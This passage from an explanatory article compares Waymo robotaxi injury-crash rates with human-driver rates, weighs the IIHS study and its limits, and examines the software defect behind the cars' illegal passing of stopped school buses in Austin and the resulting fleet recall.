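| IIHS | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Waymo counts all of its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police records from the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

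The IIHS result matters because it comes from outside the company, but it rests on only 64 driverless crashes. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that robotaxis often drive empty, which lowers injury rates because fewer people are in the car. The study period ended before the August 2025 release that introduced the school-bus defect.

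### A good average and a repeated failure

Smart Cities Dive reports that Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, responded to the IIHS study by arguing that people should judge the technology on data from millions of miles, not on a viral video or an isolated incident. That is a reasonable way to judge whether robotaxis reduce injuries overall. It doesn't help much in judging how they behave around school buses, because a car that illegally passes a bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash rate.

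Even collisions at school buses might barely change how Waymo's average injury rate compares with that of human drivers. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's rate works out to about 182 injury crashes, and the human rate to about 1,023. If ten of the cars that passed school buses had each injured a child, Waymo's total would have been 192, which is 81% below the human figure instead of 82%.

A narrower category would have been more sensitive to additional crashes. Waymo reports 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93. Ten more would have lowered the reduction relative to human drivers from 93% to 82%. A figure for crashes near school buses would be even more sensitive, but such crashes, like the deaths that Kalra and Paddock studied, are too rare to measure quickly.

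It is also possible that Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses less often than people do. Austin's school district mailed more than 6,700 citations to drivers of all kinds in the months starting August 2025, and Waymo's 19 incidents are about 0.3% of that number. Waymo did better than average if its cars made up more than about 0.3% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each of its cars had encountered, but the answer is not public.

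The robotaxis' violations still differ from those of several thousand separate drivers because all 3,067 recalled cars had the affected software. The same mistake could recur in any of them on any school day until Waymo corrected it. The shared software also let Waymo update the whole fleet in under two weeks, which no one could do with human drivers.
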